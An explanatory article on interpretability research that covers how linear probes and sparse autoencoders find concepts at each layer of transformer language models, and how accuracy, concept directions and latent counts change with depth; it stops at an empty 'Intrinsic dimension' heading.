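# Finding concepts at every layer of a transformer: how counts, quality and costs change with depth

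## What does it mean to probe a transformer for concepts at every layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built layers. Between layers, the text exists only as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode. Some of them look for concepts, which are human-understandable properties that the activations may encode, such as "is in French" or "is false". Probing for concepts at every layer means repeating this search at each layer, instead of at one chosen layer, and comparing the results.

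Researchers search for concepts in two main ways. They can train a small classifier on labelled examples of one concept, or train a large dictionary of directions without labels and work out afterwards what its entries stand for. Both methods work at any layer, but a concept count from one can't be converted into a count from the other.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the case of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer then adds to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as a sum, here with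 m for the second term:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the token's vector after layer l, a_l is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and m_l is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. A model needs both to interpret a word like "pain", which means bread in French and suffering in English, because only the neighbouring tokens show which meaning applies.

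The running vector h is called the residual stream, a term Rai and colleagues credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer only adds to the stream, so much of what it holds after layer 10 is still there after layer 11.

We can therefore take activations at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both additions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses all three. The smallest model it covers has 26 layers, and so 78 sites.

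Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons use relative depth, the layer index divided by the number of layers. Layer 13 of 26 has a relative depth of 0.5. Many papers count layers from zero, so relative depth can be off by one layer, which matters in a 12-layer model but hardly at all in a 46-layer one.

### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer encodes the concept "is in French". Gurnee and colleagues ran text in several languages through their models, averaged the activations over each sequence, and trained a classifier to predict the language from the average. A linear probe is a classifier of this kind that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector of the same length as the activation. If the probe also works on text it was not trained on,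 that vector is a candidate concept direction, a direction in activation space whose presence signals the concept. The researcher then trains a new probe on the next layer's activations, using the same texts and labels.

The difference-of-means probe needs no training at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the average activation of the positive examples and subtract the average of the negative ones:

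θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. French texts average (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and other texts average (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), so θ is (0.8, 0, −0.4). A new text with activation (1.0, 0.3, 0.2) scores 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72. The point halfway between the two averages scores 0.28. The new text scores higher than that, so the probe classifies it as French.

The more common way to set the weights is logistic regression, which adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark point out that if a second property varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the one the researcher wants, logistic regression tilts the direction it finds away from the second property. The tilted direction separates the examples well but is no longer the concept's own. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes classified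 about as accurately as the alternatives, and the directions they found had more causal effect, meaning that editing the activations along those directions did more to make the model treat false statements as true. The causal test matters because, as Rai and colleagues warn, a probe's accuracy shows only that activations and labels correlate, not that the model uses the information.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also builds probes from a support vector machine, which is fitted to leave the widest gap between the two classes, and from a small non-linear network.

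What a probe learns depends on the examples used to train it. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for "is a politician". If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may have learned "is a person"; if they are the names of other people, it may have learned "is about politics". Similarly, a probe for French trained with only English negatives may have learned "is not English". The blog Astral Codex Ten raises a related worry that a model may have several directions for what a person would call one concept, such as cats as pets and cats in biology, and that a probe finds whichever of them its examples cover.

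### Superposition

An alternative to using labels is to inspect each neuron, meaning each individual number in an activation, and see what it responds to. This sometimes works. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond to French, and in a model with 70 million parameters, switching one off raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

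The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to each other, such as (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for legal text. The activation for a purely French token has a value of 1 along the French direction and −0.5 along the other two, so ignoring negative values recovers the right answer. If French and code are both present, each has a value of 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three are present, they sum to zero. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, and any method for undoing it has to look for more directions than there are dimensions while assuming that most are inactive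 on any given token. Bricken and colleagues, who used this reasoning to justify their dictionaries, were agnostic about whether a network is really made of such directions or whether they are just a convenient description.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues write its two halves as

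f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies an activation x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function σ that sets weak or negative values to zero. The result f has one number for each dictionary entry, nearly all of them zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each direction in the dictionary (a column of W_dec) by its number in f and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", a word they also use for the concepts in the model. Lieberum and colleagues use separate terms because a latent may not correspond to a concept.

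The three directions above can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with an offset of −0.1 for each, and the decoder's offset is zero. A French token has x = (2.1, 0.1). Its component is 2.1 along the French direction and negative along the other two, so f = (2.0, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2.0, 0), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over billions of activations to keep a total of two terms low:

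loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Without the second, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could copy its input by using many latents at once, and its individual entries would have no clear meaning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, penalise the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty). Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on every token (TopK), partly because the L1 penalty shrinks every activation, even those that should be large.

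Training does not label the latents, so afterwards someone has to look at the texts on which a latent fires and notice, for example, that they are in French. In automated interpretation, a language model does this instead, writing a description of each latent and then testing it.

Researchers describe a dictionary with a handful of numbers. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Definition | Example |
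|---|---|---|
| Width | The number of latents, which the researcher fixes before training | Activations of 512 numbers and 4,096 latents: width 4,096, or eight times the dimension |
| L0 | The average number of latents active on a token | 40, 60 and 50 active latents on three tokens: L0 of 50 |
| Explained variance | One minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation | Error of 20 against 80 for the average: FVU of 0.25, explained variance of 75% |
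| Delta loss | The rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Loss rises from 2.50 to 2.62: delta loss of 0.12 |

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average (L0), and the dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

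Delta loss is a poor way to compare one site with another. Lieberum and colleagues found that it was consistently higher in the residual stream than at the other two sites, even though explained variance was roughly comparable across all three. They conjecture that this is because everything later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the stream, whereas one sublayer's output is a small addition to it.

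Some papers report the share of loss "recovered", where zero is the loss with the activations removed. Gao and colleagues show that this measure overstates quality. Their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Removing the residual stream raises the loss so much that nearly any reconstruction scores well.

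### A list of concepts or a number of latents

The two methods differ most in what the researcher has to supply, which for linear probes is a list of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues probed for a little over 100 concepts, so they could not have found more than that in any layer, even if the layer encoded more. Rai and colleagues call this a targeted study. Its limit is that a model may encode properties that nobody put on the list.

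Rai and colleagues call SAE studies open-ended because they aim to enumerate everything an activation encodes, but the researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has. If one dictionary of 16,384 latents is trained at layer 3 and another at layer 20, both will have 16,384 entries, whatever the layers encode.

In the 34-million-latent dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Wider dictionaries also tend to divide concepts more finely, which is called feature splitting. For example, one latent for French might be replaced by several for French verbs, French legal prose and so on. The number of concepts therefore depends partly on how finely one chooses to divide them. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model were reporting different results by 2024–25, which is hard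 to reconcile with a fixed inventory of concepts.

The two approaches can be combined. Gao and colleagues took 61 labelled tasks, some of them on properties a good dictionary should contain, such as sentiment or language, and measured how well the single best latent predicted the labels for each task. This shows whether a dictionary contains a French latent, but the number of concepts counted again depends on the researcher's list.

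### Why early dictionary work stayed at one layer

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one layer, so they did not have to choose which layers to examine. When researchers applied the method to large models, they normally trained dictionaries on the residual stream at a single layer, as Lieberum and colleagues note. Researchers can run probes at every layer because probes need little compute, but SAEs need a lot and are hard to train.

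Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream at the middle layer for three reasons. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so the SAE needs less compute. It should also make cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one concept over the outputs of several layers, less of a problem, because the stream contains the sum of those outputs. And they expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract concepts. The first two reasons favour the residual stream at any depth, and only the third favours the middle layer.

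Gao and colleagues chose layers past the middle, five sixths of the way into GPT-4 and three quarters of the way into the much smaller GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer near the end that would hold many concepts without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. They based both choices on expectations about depth rather than on a comparison of dictionaries from every layer.

Some studies did cover more than one layer, mostly in small models. Cunningham and colleagues trained separate dictionaries at several layers of two Pythia models, which are small open models for research. They cite a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that fitted one dictionary to all residual-stream layers at once. Later designs build on similar ideas. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP computes, a crosscoder's latents reconstruct several layers together, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each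 latent write to the MLP outputs of its own and all later layers.

Probing only one layer can miss concepts that appear at others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports descriptions of French-specific latents at several depths of one model. The descriptions are mostly about word parts, verb endings and basic function words at layers 5, 8 and 9, and extend to phrase boundaries, links between clauses and the flow of conversation at layers 11 to 14. A researcher who trained a dictionary only at layer 8 would have found French latents, but could easily have concluded that the model's grasp of French was limited to verb endings.

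## At what depth can a labelled concept be read?

Training a linear probe at every layer is the simplest way to find where in a model a concept becomes readable. In the tests described here, probes for simple properties usually came close to their best accuracy within the first half of the model, while probes for questions that require reasoning often did so later. The depth also varied with the examples, the model and the kind of probe. A concept that is readable at two layers may lie along a different direction in each.

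### The layer sweep

To find where "is in French" becomes readable, a researcher runs each labelled text through the model once and saves the activation at every layer, always from the same site and token position (often the last token). The researcher sets some texts aside, trains one probe per layer on the rest, and plots each probe's accuracy on the held-out texts against relative depth. Every layer uses the same split, so differences in accuracy between layers can't come from differences in the texts.

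The curve can be summarised by the layer where accuracy first comes near its maximum and the layer where it peaks. Suppose the probes in a 20-layer model score 0.55 at layer 2, 0.80 at layer 4, 0.93 at layer 6, 0.95 at layer 13 and 0.91 at layer 20. If "near" means within two percentage points, accuracy is near its maximum from layer 6, a relative depth of 0.3. It peaks at layer 13, a relative depth of 0.65, which is more than twice as deep and adds two points.

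The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer of a neural network without affecting the network's own training. The paper notes that such a probe measures only how linearly separable the classes are at that layer. It also points out that fitting the classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Differences between layers therefore reflect the activations rather than chance in fitting the probe.

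A layer can contain the information needed to identify a concept without making the concept linearly separable. For example, the words of a text already determine whether it is in French, so later layers add little information about its language, but they can make French easier or harder for a linear classifier to detect. The classifier's accuracy can therefore fall as well as rise with depth.

In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed different layers of BERT, an early transformer. According to Henry's summary in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), shallow layers encoded surface and syntactic features, while deeper layers encoded semantic ones. Much of the later work starts from the expectation that more abstract concepts appear in deeper layers.

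### Simple and complex concepts in nine models

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, tested this expectation on nine open models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used nine datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering facts, emotions and reasoning, and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on 80% of the examples. These are some of their accuracies for the 40-layer LLaMA-2 13B:

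| Dataset | What the probe has to tell | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Whether a city is in the stated country | 0.481 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| STSA | Whether a film review is positive | 0.697 | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| HateEval | Whether a tweet is hate speech | 0.719 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.835 |
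| CommonClaim | Whether a common-knowledge claim is true | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| Counterfact | Whether a factual statement is true | 0.486 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| StrategyQA | Whether the answer to a multi-step question is yes | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.693 |
| Coinflip | Whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or don't | 0.475 | 0.530 | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.645 |

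For cities, film reviews and hate speech, the probe was within about a point of its best score by a quarter of the way through the model. On the two reasoning datasets, it took until about halfway to reach that level, and then its score fell. On Coinflip the score dropped 18 points between the middle and the last layer, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have badly underestimated what was readable earlier.

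Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. The general pattern fits, but they sorted datasets into "easy" and "complex" partly by their probe curves, so datasets with early curves were more likely to be labelled easy. They also measure difficulty independently, by the average accuracy of three language models that answered the questions directly. On that measure, CommonClaim (0.65) and Sarcasm (0.66) are harder than StrategyQA (0.70) and Counterfact (0.71), yet they class the first two as easy and the other two as complex.

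CommonClaim should probably not count as an early concept. At the first layer of LLaMA-2 13B, the probe's accuracy is 0.741 but its F1 score is 0.034. F1 combines the share of positive examples that a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, so a value this low means that the probe gave nearly every claim the more common label. By half depth, F1 has risen to 0.515, but accuracy has risen by less than two percentage points because it started at about the score a probe would get by always giving that label.

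A probe's score at a given depth depends on the examples as well as the concept, so it is misleading to speak of the depth of a concept alone. The Cities, CommonClaim and Counterfact datasets all label the same concept, "is true", but a quarter of the way through LLaMA-2 13B the probe scores 0.985 on Cities and 0.763 on Counterfact. Perhaps the model has learned which country a city is in better than it has learned the facts in Counterfact.

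Jin and colleagues summarise their accuracy curves with two measures of their own. The jumping point is the first relative depth at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. This misses gradual gains. If accuracy rises by 5% per layer, from 0.50 to 0.81 over ten layers, there is no jumping point. The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but the formula as written picks the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which on a flat curve is the final layer. They often report early converging points, so they presumably computed something closer to the start of the plateau.

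The depth at which a concept could be read also varied with the model and the input format. Within a family, accuracy tended to converge at a smaller relative depth and peak higher in larger models, although the opposite held for Qwen models on Coinflip. A quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy on Cities was 0.583 in Qwen-1.8B and 0.985 in LLaMA-2 13B. When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each text, the accuracy curves for Gemma-2B shifted towards later layers.

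Relative depth may not be the right scale for comparing models. *END* (2025), a study of how to remove noise from a model's context, probed for whether a piece of context was useful. The best layers in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B were around 10 to 15, much the same as in the 32-layer 8B model. Layer 13 is at a relative depth of 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one. For this concept, layer number predicted readability better than relative depth did.

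### Concepts that form over a range of layers

A layer sweep treats each layer separately. Henry, an independent researcher, tried to describe how a concept takes shape from one layer to the next in *The Concept Allocation Zone* and a companion paper on how concept directions change. Henry is the sole author of both papers and of the validation study they rely on, so someone else needs to check the results. In August 2026 Henry revised both papers and withdrew several of their claims. The figures below come from the revised versions.

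The main measure is separation, which compares the distance between two classes with the spread inside them:

S(l) = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ / √(½ (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻))

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples at layer l, and tr Σ is the variance of one class summed over all the numbers in the activation. If the averages are 3 apart and each class has a total variance of 4, S is 3/2 = 1.5. Unlike probe accuracy, separation requires no training, but Henry notes that the best linear classifier can perform differently at two layers with the same S.

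Two other measures are coherence, the share of total variance that lies along the direction of greatest variance, and velocity, the smoothed change in S from one layer to the next.

Henry plots S against depth and cuts the curve at the low points between its peaks. Each piece is a Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ). Every layer belongs to a zone, and a single zone can span the whole model. Across seven concepts and 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the curve often had more than one peak. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, separation for temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the main peak ranges from layer 13 for negation to layer 45 for credibility.

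When a concept has several peaks, it is unclear which one gives its depth. Henry had predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models, as the BERT result suggests. Each zone had a score that combined the height of its peak, its coherence and its width. When the highest-scoring zone set the depth, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05, no better than chance. When the tallest peak set the depth, the correlation was 0.43. The validation study, with 17 concepts, found 0.40. A shared order may well exist, but the evidence for it depends on which peak is used to set the depth. The paper made seven predictions in advance, and the seven-concept data confirmed none of them.

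The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), computes a concept's difference-of-means direction at each layer and measures how far it turns between the start and end of a zone. It uses the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, across 493 combinations of 29 models and 17 concepts. It was below 0.1 in 15.4% of combinations.

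Some of that turning could be estimation error, since each direction comes from only about 250 pairs of texts. Henry tested this by splitting the pairs in half and estimating the direction from each half at the same layer. The cosine between the two estimates averaged 0.970 across seven models, so error explains little of the drop to 0.285. This check somewhat understates the error, because it uses the layer where separation peaks, and directions at the start of a zone are noisier. The average rotation also depends on where the method draws zone boundaries, because longer zones compare layers further apart and so show more rotation.

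The paper then asks whether it is better to take the direction after it has stopped turning. It uses ablation, which removes a direction u from an activation h:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

If removing u at some layer leaves the two classes less separated at the model's last layer, u was carrying some of the separation. Henry compared removal at the peak of each zone with removal just after the zone ends. Removal at the later layer worked better in 341 of 493 combinations (69.2%), but that layer is always deeper, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with removal at control layers of similar depth, it worked better in only 263 combinations (53.3%), about what chance would give. So the advantage came from depth and had little to do with whether the direction had settled.

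The first version of that control supported the opposite conclusion. It removed one layer while the treatment removed several, and on the current data it gives the settled layers a win rate of 94.5%. Henry deserves credit for correcting it, but the error shows how easily a comparison between layers can go wrong.

### Does a probe work at another layer?

If a concept's direction changes between layers, a probe from one layer should do worse at another. Suppose the difference-of-means direction at layer 5 has a cosine of 0.285 with the one at layer 20, where the class averages are 10 apart. The layer 20 averages are then only 2.85 apart along the layer 5 direction. The layer 5 probe may still work at layer 20 if the activations there vary little along its direction.

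Direct tests are scarce. The clearest is in the preprint *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which trained probes to predict a model's preferences and tested each layer's probe on the activations of every other layer. Probes from layer 26 onwards predicted preferences well at any other layer in that range. Probes from the early part of the model did poorly in the late part, and late probes did poorly in the early part. The directions of the early and late probes were also close to perpendicular. The study concludes that the preference direction stays stable across most of the network.

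This is compatible with Henry's finding, despite the apparent conflict, because Henry's average includes many comparisons between distant layers. The average cosine between the end of a zone and the next layer was 0.828, excluding zones that end at the last layer. For concepts with several peaks, Henry found that the average cosine between the shallow and deep peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. A concept direction therefore seems to change little between neighbouring late layers and a lot between early and late ones. How far this holds beyond preferences and Henry's 17 concepts is an open question.

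The directions for individual concepts could also rotate between layers while the relations between the concepts stay fixed. Henry cites a 2026 study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues found that the arrangement of the concepts relative to one another was stable across depth, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. If all the directions rotated together, this arrangement would stay the same, but a probe from an earlier layer would still fail at a later one.

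### From accuracy to representation

Probe accuracies are evidence about a model only if they reflect the model rather than the probe. Each LLaMA-2 13B activation has 5,120 numbers, and Cities provides about 1,200 training statements, so a linear probe can classify the training set perfectly under almost any labels. Testing on new statements removes much of this worry but not all of it, because a probe that has memorised which words go with which label can also do well on new sentences that contain those words.

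A control task checks for this. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe on these labels and compares its accuracy with that of the original probe. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

A layer sweep can partly substitute for a control task. On Cities, the same kind of probe trained on the same statements scores 0.481 at the first layer and 0.985 a quarter of the way through. The probe's size can't explain that rise, so the activations must have changed. Part of the change might still be attention moving information about individual words to the position where the probe reads, which a control task would help to detect. The argument is weaker for HateEval, where the probe already scores 0.719 after one layer and never gets above 0.839, so much of what it reads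 could be vocabulary.

The choice of negative examples determined what the politician probe learned, and it matters in a layer sweep too. In the validation study, 31 people checked 180 of Henry's text pairs, each meant to contain one text that expresses a concept and one that does not, and 119 pairs passed. None of the ten pairs for moral valence passed, because the negative texts were morally bad rather than morally neutral. A probe easily separates such pairs, but it detects whether a text is morally good or bad rather than whether it is about morality, and the two may become readable at different depths. Henry replies that leaving out the three worst concepts does not change the overall share of 69.2%, but this doesn't show at what depth moral valence is readable.

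Low accuracy can also mislead, because it may reflect the type of probe or the token position. Henry compared difference-of-means directions with logistic regression in six models, using AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Difference-of-means averaged 0.965 and logistic regression 0.998. Most of the gap came from a few concepts, such as threat severity, causation and authorization, which logistic regression read almost perfectly. A sweep with difference-of-means probes alone could have placed these concepts too deep or missed them. Henry reads only the last token, but cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which harmfulness was readable at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal only at a later token.

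Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy tends to overstate how accurate that layer is. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.60 at all 40 layers of a model and the test set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 40 layers would score about 0.71 on average. With 1,200 test examples, it would score about 0.63. Real errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same texts, so the inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of held-out examples and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set.

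This bias affects the peak more than the overall shape. On Coinflip, even with only 500 questions, the LLaMA-2 13B probe's accuracy rises almost 30 points between 25% and 50% depth, far more than chance would produce. On STSA, the accuracies at 50% and 83% depth differ by only 0.2 points, so calling either layer the best would mean very little. Henry found the same instability when choosing layers from separation curves. In seven models, the two halves of the data gave the same layer for between 6 and 14 of the 17 concepts.

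A probe can read a concept accurately even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Ablation tests this more directly. In 472 of Henry's combinations, removing the concept direction reduced separation at the last layer by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The damage therefore depends on which direction is removed, but a random direction is a weak comparison because in thousands of dimensions it barely overlaps with anything. The 66.3% average also excludes 21 combinations, nearly all in two GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation at all.

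A failed ablation is just as hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, a newly trained probe was as accurate after the estimated direction was removed as before, at about 0.95, whereas in GPT-2 the same step lowered accuracy from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry attributes this to Gemma spreading each concept over many more directions, so that 250 pairs are too few to estimate one reliably. By one estimate, Gemma would need about 15 times as many labelled pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction.

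Henry also concedes that the test is partly circular. The method finds a direction by comparing class averages, removes it, and then measures the distance between class averages, so only the effect that persists in later layers counts as evidence. The validation study included a small behavioural pilot that avoided this problem by measuring the model's next-token predictions. Removing a concept direction changed the predictions more than removing a random one in 27 of 28 models. But removing it at the layer where separation peaked had no more effect than removing it at a matched control layer. So the models used these directions, but intervening where a concept was easiest to read was not especially effective, which matters when choosing layers for steering.

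## Do deeper layers hold more concepts?

No method can yet count all the concepts in a layer. Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary, so they look at other quantities, such as how many latents it takes to describe a token or how many dimensions the activations occupy. Most of these are low in the first layers, higher in some later layers, and lower again at the end. But they mainly reflect how much is active at once. A layer could have more concepts active on each token than the layer before it without being able to represent more concepts overall.

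The number of latents in a layer's dictionary doesn't measure how many concepts the layer holds, because researchers choose that number. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream at seven widths, from 16,384 latents to 1,048,576, a 64-fold increase for the same model. Their main release has more than 30 million latents in total, but they expect many of them to overlap, and the total would have been different if they had picked other widths.

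### Latents that ever fire

One fix is to leave out the dead latents, but the number of live ones depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 had less than half as many latents as Templeton and colleagues' largest for Claude, but more live ones, about 15 million against 12 million, because only 7% were dead. To prevent dead latents, Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. In tests without such measures, up to 90% of latents died. The training method probably explains more of the gap between the two dictionaries than any difference between Claude and GPT-4.

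The number of live latents doesn't even rise steadily with width. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained small dictionaries on Pythia-12B, an open model with 36 layers, and counted the latents that fired at least once during training:

| Width | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that ever fired | 32 | 54 | 120 | 170 | 211 | 122 |

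Taken at face value, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 made 89 concepts disappear from the model.

The count also depends on how much text the researcher runs. A latent that fires at random once every 20 million tokens on average has a 61% chance of not firing in the usual sample of 10 million, so most of these latents would be counted as dead even though they work. Wider dictionaries have more rare latents, because the average firing rate is L0 divided by width. With an L0 of 50, the average is 0.3% of tokens at a width of 16,384 and 0.01% at 524,288.

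Differences in training needs also complicate comparisons of live latents across depth. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for the earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens to converge. If every layer gets the same amount of training, the early dictionaries will be further from convergence, and their live latents may differ for that reason alone.

### How many latents does a token need?

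A more promising measure is the L0 needed to reach a fixed explained variance. If a dictionary at layer 3 explains 80% of the variance with 20 active latents per token and one at layer 20 needs 60, the later layer seems to have about three times as much going on. This works only if the two dictionaries are equally wide, as a formula from Gao and colleagues makes clear. They fitted it in 2024 to the reconstruction error of dictionaries for GPT-4:

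L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Here n is the dictionary's width, k is the number of active latents, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on width, so it sets a floor on L.

With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.42 at a width of 131,072 and 0.36 at 1,048,576, and no width brings it below 0.20. The narrower dictionary needs about 88 active latents to reach 0.36, so the L0 needed to explain 64% of the variance at this one layer of GPT-4 depends on the dictionary's width.

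A later paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found a similar benefit from width in dictionaries trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole abstract. With 16 active latents, the error fell with width n as n^(−0.12) for astronomy and n^(−0.13) for computer science, so each doubling of width cut the error by 8 or 9%.

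Neither result shows whether the benefit of width changes with depth, because Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer of GPT-4 and the embeddings have no layers to compare. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' sweep over the layers of GPT-2 small, which kept the number of latents at 32,768 and L0 at 32. In the residual stream, the error rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. A layer with a higher error at the same L0 would need more active latents to reach the same explained variance, so the L0 measure should rise and fall in the same way.

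The error peaked earlier, around layer 6 of 12, for the vectors that the attention and MLP sublayers add to the residual stream. The stream retains much of what earlier layers added, so its later peak may come partly from accumulation rather than from later layers adding more.

A higher error also doesn't necessarily mean more concepts. Gao and colleagues suspect that the floor in their formula exists because activations contain some structure that a dictionary models poorly, or even noise. When they trained dictionaries on random numbers with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, the error fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for the real activations. If later layers contain more of this hard-to-model material, their error will be higher even if they have no more concepts than earlier ones. Fitting the exponent at every layer would help distinguish an increase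 in concepts from an increase in hard-to-model material.

Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they guess that more concepts are active there. That makes sense, since the 60th token of a contract has more context to represent than the second. A comparison between layers therefore has to use the same token positions.

### Sparsity in BERT

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to estimate the number of active concepts more directly. They broke activations down into sums of learned directions, much as an SAE does but without an encoder, and looked for a measure that recovered the right number on artificial data. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the number, because many coefficients were tiny. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one worked better. If a token has coefficients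 of 2, 1 and 0.5, this gives 3.5/2 = 1.75, so three active directions count as 1.75 fully active ones. Their preferred measure, normalised loss, also includes a penalty for whatever the directions fail to reconstruct.

Deng and colleagues measured sparsity, or how few directions are active, at every layer of four small BERT models, using the opening passages of Wikipedia articles. Sparsity was highest in the embedding layer, where each token still has its starting vector. It fell with depth, then rose again in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the models detect more high-level properties as depth increases, then keep only what is needed for the prediction in the last layers.

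Gao and colleagues found roughly the same shape in GPT-2 small, which is encouraging because they used a different method. But the BERT models have at most eight layers and were trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. On the artificial data, the measure was accurate only up to about 20 active concepts and then levelled off, so it could miss differences between layers that have more.

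### Intrinsic dimension

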